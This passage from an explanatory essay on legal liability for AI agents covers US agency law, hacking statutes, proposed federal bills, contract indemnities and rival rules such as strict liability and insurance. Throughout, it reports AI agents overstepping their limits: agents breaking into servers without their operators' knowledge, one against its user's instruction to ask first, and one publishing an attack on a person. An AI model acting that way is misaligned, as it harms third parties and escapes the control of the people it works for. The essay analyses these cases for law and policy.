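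American law mostly reaches the same result by treating an agent as a tool. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The AI agent is therefore not an "agent" in the legal sense, and a company can't claim that it was acting for its own purposes. Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, a contract can also bind a company even if its software agreed to the terms and no person reviewed them. If Alice's agent had clicked "I agree" on the class's cancellation policy, the policy would probably have bound her, even if she was asleep at the time.

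California has gone further with AB 316. According to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), defendants can no longer argue that an AI autonomously caused the harm. This does not make them strictly liable. Someone who sues Company Y for negligence still has to prove that Y was careless, and Y can still argue that its precautions were reasonable.

The tool theory is weakest in criminal law. Prosecutors who use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, must be ready to prove that defendants knew at the time the facts that made their access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, who would not rely on the Act in its current form for such cases. On the night OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI appears to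 have known they were there.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, disagrees. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it hadn't known they might. After several incidents, he thinks, a company acts at least knowingly. But a company can know that agents sometimes break into servers without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one at the time, so his argument supports a charge of recklessness much better than one of knowledge. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told senators that OpenAI's own reports would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". His comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but an employee would have had the guilty knowledge that prosecutors need, and the law doesn't recognise such knowledge in an agent.

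### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to fill this gap. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would treat operators and developers differently, according to a summary by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

An operator would come under the hacking law if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them.

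The standard for holding a developer liable is close to negligence. A developer that had never tested its model for hacking ability could still be liable if it had reason to suspect the model could hack. OpenAI was running a hacking test in July, so it could hardly deny knowing what its agents could do. A case against it would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and nobody would have to prove that staff knew about Hugging Face.

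The operator's test is harder to interpret, because MeriTalk's wording applies the recklessness to the agent. Alice knowingly ran her agent, which recognised that breaking into Z was a high-impact action and went ahead anyway. That would look reckless in a person, so on a literal reading Alice could face a hacking charge even though she had told the agent to ask her first. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* also quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley described the idea differently, saying users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that version, the court would look at Alice's own conduct, and she should not be liable. An operator who had read reports of the agent hacking other companies and still left it running overnight without limits might be.

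The second version is much fairer, and it gives operators a reason to take precautions, since they can control how they deploy an agent but not how it interprets a locked server. Its weakness, as usual with recklessness, is that operators who learned nothing about their agents would be the hardest to convict, though developers could not avoid conviction that way.

The bill is also narrow. It concerns hacking, so it would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, whom MJ Rathbun attacked in a blog post.

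The bill's progress is uncertain. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, while Hawley's press release that day, carried by Targeted News Service, said they had "announced" it. Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, and many Republican senators worry more about competition with China.

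Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, announced a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, the same month. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties such as Z's other customers have the most difficulty with existing law.

### Contracts that leave customers with the risk

Lawmakers are considering making developers pay, but some AI companies are using their contracts to shift that burden to customers. Dickinson Wright quotes one of the biggest providers' updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. Meta's terms for its business agents, which took effect on 30 October 2026, reportedly go further. Under30CEO's *AI Liability*, which relies on other outlets' accounts of the contract, reports that customers must defend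 Meta against claims arising from those agents and cover its losses and legal fees.

OpenAI has a milder version in its terms for ChatGPT Business Hub, which it launched in November. The terms originally seemed to make businesses give up a wide range of claims against OpenAI. The company changed them within hours of a journalist's enquiry, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. The revised terms limit the release to claims that arise from a business's own "Business Agent", essentially a chatbot for that business. One lawyer told Digiday that a customer could still sue for money, though it would not be very practical.

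Such terms do not bind outsiders, so a stranger harmed by a customer's agent could still sue the provider. But if the customer has promised to cover the provider's losses, the provider can pass its share of the compensation on to the customer. Suppose a court orders £100,000 in compensation and finds the provider 60% at fault and the customer 40%. The provider pays £60,000, then recovers it from the customer under the contract. The customer ends up paying the full £100,000, including the share for the provider's carelessness.

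Providers have some good reasons for these terms. They cannot know how each customer will use an agent or what passwords it will have. A provider that charges £20 a month could not sensibly accept unlimited liability when a customer connects the agent to a hospital's records. Two large companies with their own lawyers can also agree a fair division of the risk and adjust the price.

A small company rarely gets to negotiate, and it learns very little about the risk it accepts. A customer who reads a warning that an agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions", like the one in Company Y's terms, cannot tell which actions it might take, how often, or what would prevent them. The IMDA group worried that if every company could protect itself with such a warning, end users would bear all the risk. It recommended that providers describe an agent's limits in language users can understand. Singapore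 already has laws that restrict some unfair disclaimers.

Whether it is fair to make somebody pay when they lacked information depends partly on why they lacked it. Jer Crane could have looked up what the key in PocketOS's files permitted, so it would be fair to charge PocketOS for that part of its customers' losses. Alice could not have looked up how Company Y's agent would react to a locked server, because only Y and the developer could have tested it. Payment is also a lighter burden than blame. People accept that a bakery should compensate a customer for a stone in a loaf even if the baker took every precaution, partly because the bakery earns money from the bread and can spread the cost over many loaves. A large AI provider can do the same, but a small customer who pays for one disaster cannot. Making that customer "solely responsible" puts the cost on the party with the least knowledge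 and the least ability to absorb it.

### Rival rules for who should pay

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the main dispute as whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. The table compares the leading proposals by whether liability depends on what the operator knew.

| Proposal | Does the operator's knowledge matter? | Likely result in Alice's case |
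|---|---|---|
| Whoever delegated the task pays if they were careless | Yes, including what they should have known | Alice probably pays nothing |
| Whoever delegated the task always pays | No | Alice pays |
| The maker pays for a defective product | Mostly not, unless the operator ignored a warning or misused the agent | Y or the developer pays |
| The operator pays as a dog owner does, under the older common-law rule | Yes, the operator must have known the agent was dangerous | Alice pays only if it had done something similar before |
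| The operator pays as a dog owner does, under many modern statutes | No | Alice pays |
| Operators or makers must carry insurance | Not for the victim, though it may affect the premium | The insurer pays, if the policy covers hacking |

The argument for holding whoever delegated the task liable is that they chose the task, benefit from it and decided what the agent could access. This works well for a business that gives an agent access to live systems. But if the rule applied to everyone regardless of fault, Alice would have to pay for a hack that she had tried to prevent and that Y was much better placed to stop. She probably couldn't afford to, so the victims might get little. Victims would also have to find the person who delegated the task, and Shambaugh could not find Rathbun's operator.

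Product liability would put the cost of harm on the makers of AI systems. Senator Josh Hawley defends it on the principle that whoever makes a dangerous product should pay when it hurts people. He and Senator Dick Durbin have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers, and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", such as contract terms that leave the customer with all the liability. Without a new statute, a federal court in Florida has already allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), according to Dickinson Wright. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers defective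 AI systems that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

A victim would still have to show a defect. An assistant that hacks a server against its user's instructions is defective by almost any definition. The office manager's lost contracts are a harder case, because a human assistant might also have trusted the folder's name. The more freedom an agent has, the harder it is to distinguish a defect from ordinary bad judgement.

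Strict liability can still give makers a reason to be careful, because a maker whose agent causes fewer accidents pays less, even though every maker is equally liable for each accident. Critics also object that strict liability removes this incentive. The Business Times argues that a company that tests thoroughly would face the same exposure as one that releases something half-finished, and so would have no reason to test, which is wrong as a general claim. Suppose two makers' agents each do 100,000 jobs a year, and each accident costs £5,000. A maker whose agent causes an accident once in 10,000 jobs pays £50,000 a year, while one whose agent causes an accident once in 1,000 jobs pays £500,000. The objection is stronger when applied to users, who might grow careless if somebody else always paid.

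The more serious worry in the IMDA paper is that liability would have no natural limit. An agent can leak the records of thousands of strangers, far more people than a faulty toaster is likely to harm. The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. A one-step limit might compensate Z but not the people whose identities were stolen, who had even less power to protect themselves. A cap on the amount would spread the shortfall more fairly.

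The comparison with dogs, which Tigard also draws, is useful because the law has applied two different rules to their owners. Under the older common-law rule, owners were strictly liable only if they knew their dog was dangerous, often because it had already bitten someone. Many American states now make owners liable for the first bite too. Kajunju's argument about repeated hacks applies the older rule to AI companies. But thousands of customers may run the same model, so a single well-publicised attack could put all of them on notice, whereas a dog's record concerns only that dog. This seems reasonable for developers and large deployers, who can be expected to follow such reports, but it would be harsh on Alice. An update to the model could also make an old report irrelevant, or mean that a clean record is no longer evidence of safety.

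Compulsory insurance addresses the separate problem that the liable party may be unable to pay. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* that experts at a congressional panel in October discussed a scheme for catastrophic AI risks modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. That law requires the operators of American nuclear plants to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. It also limits their total liability. Under a similar scheme, victims of an AI disaster could be compensated even if the company responsible were insolvent.

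Nuclear plants are few, expensive and licensed, whereas anybody can install OpenClaw on a home computer. A scheme like Price-Anderson could therefore cover the largest developers but would probably miss an operator like Rathbun's. Insurers would also struggle to set prices, because agents have a short record of accidents and change every few months. A liability insurer pays only if somebody is liable, so insurance has to accompany one of the other rules.

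The IMDA group suggested a smaller change that would work with any of them. A court could presume that the maker or deployer was at fault unless it produced records showing otherwise. In Alice's case, Z would no longer have to prove what had gone wrong inside a model it had never seen. Company Y and the developer would have to explain it, and they would lose if neither had kept the logs.
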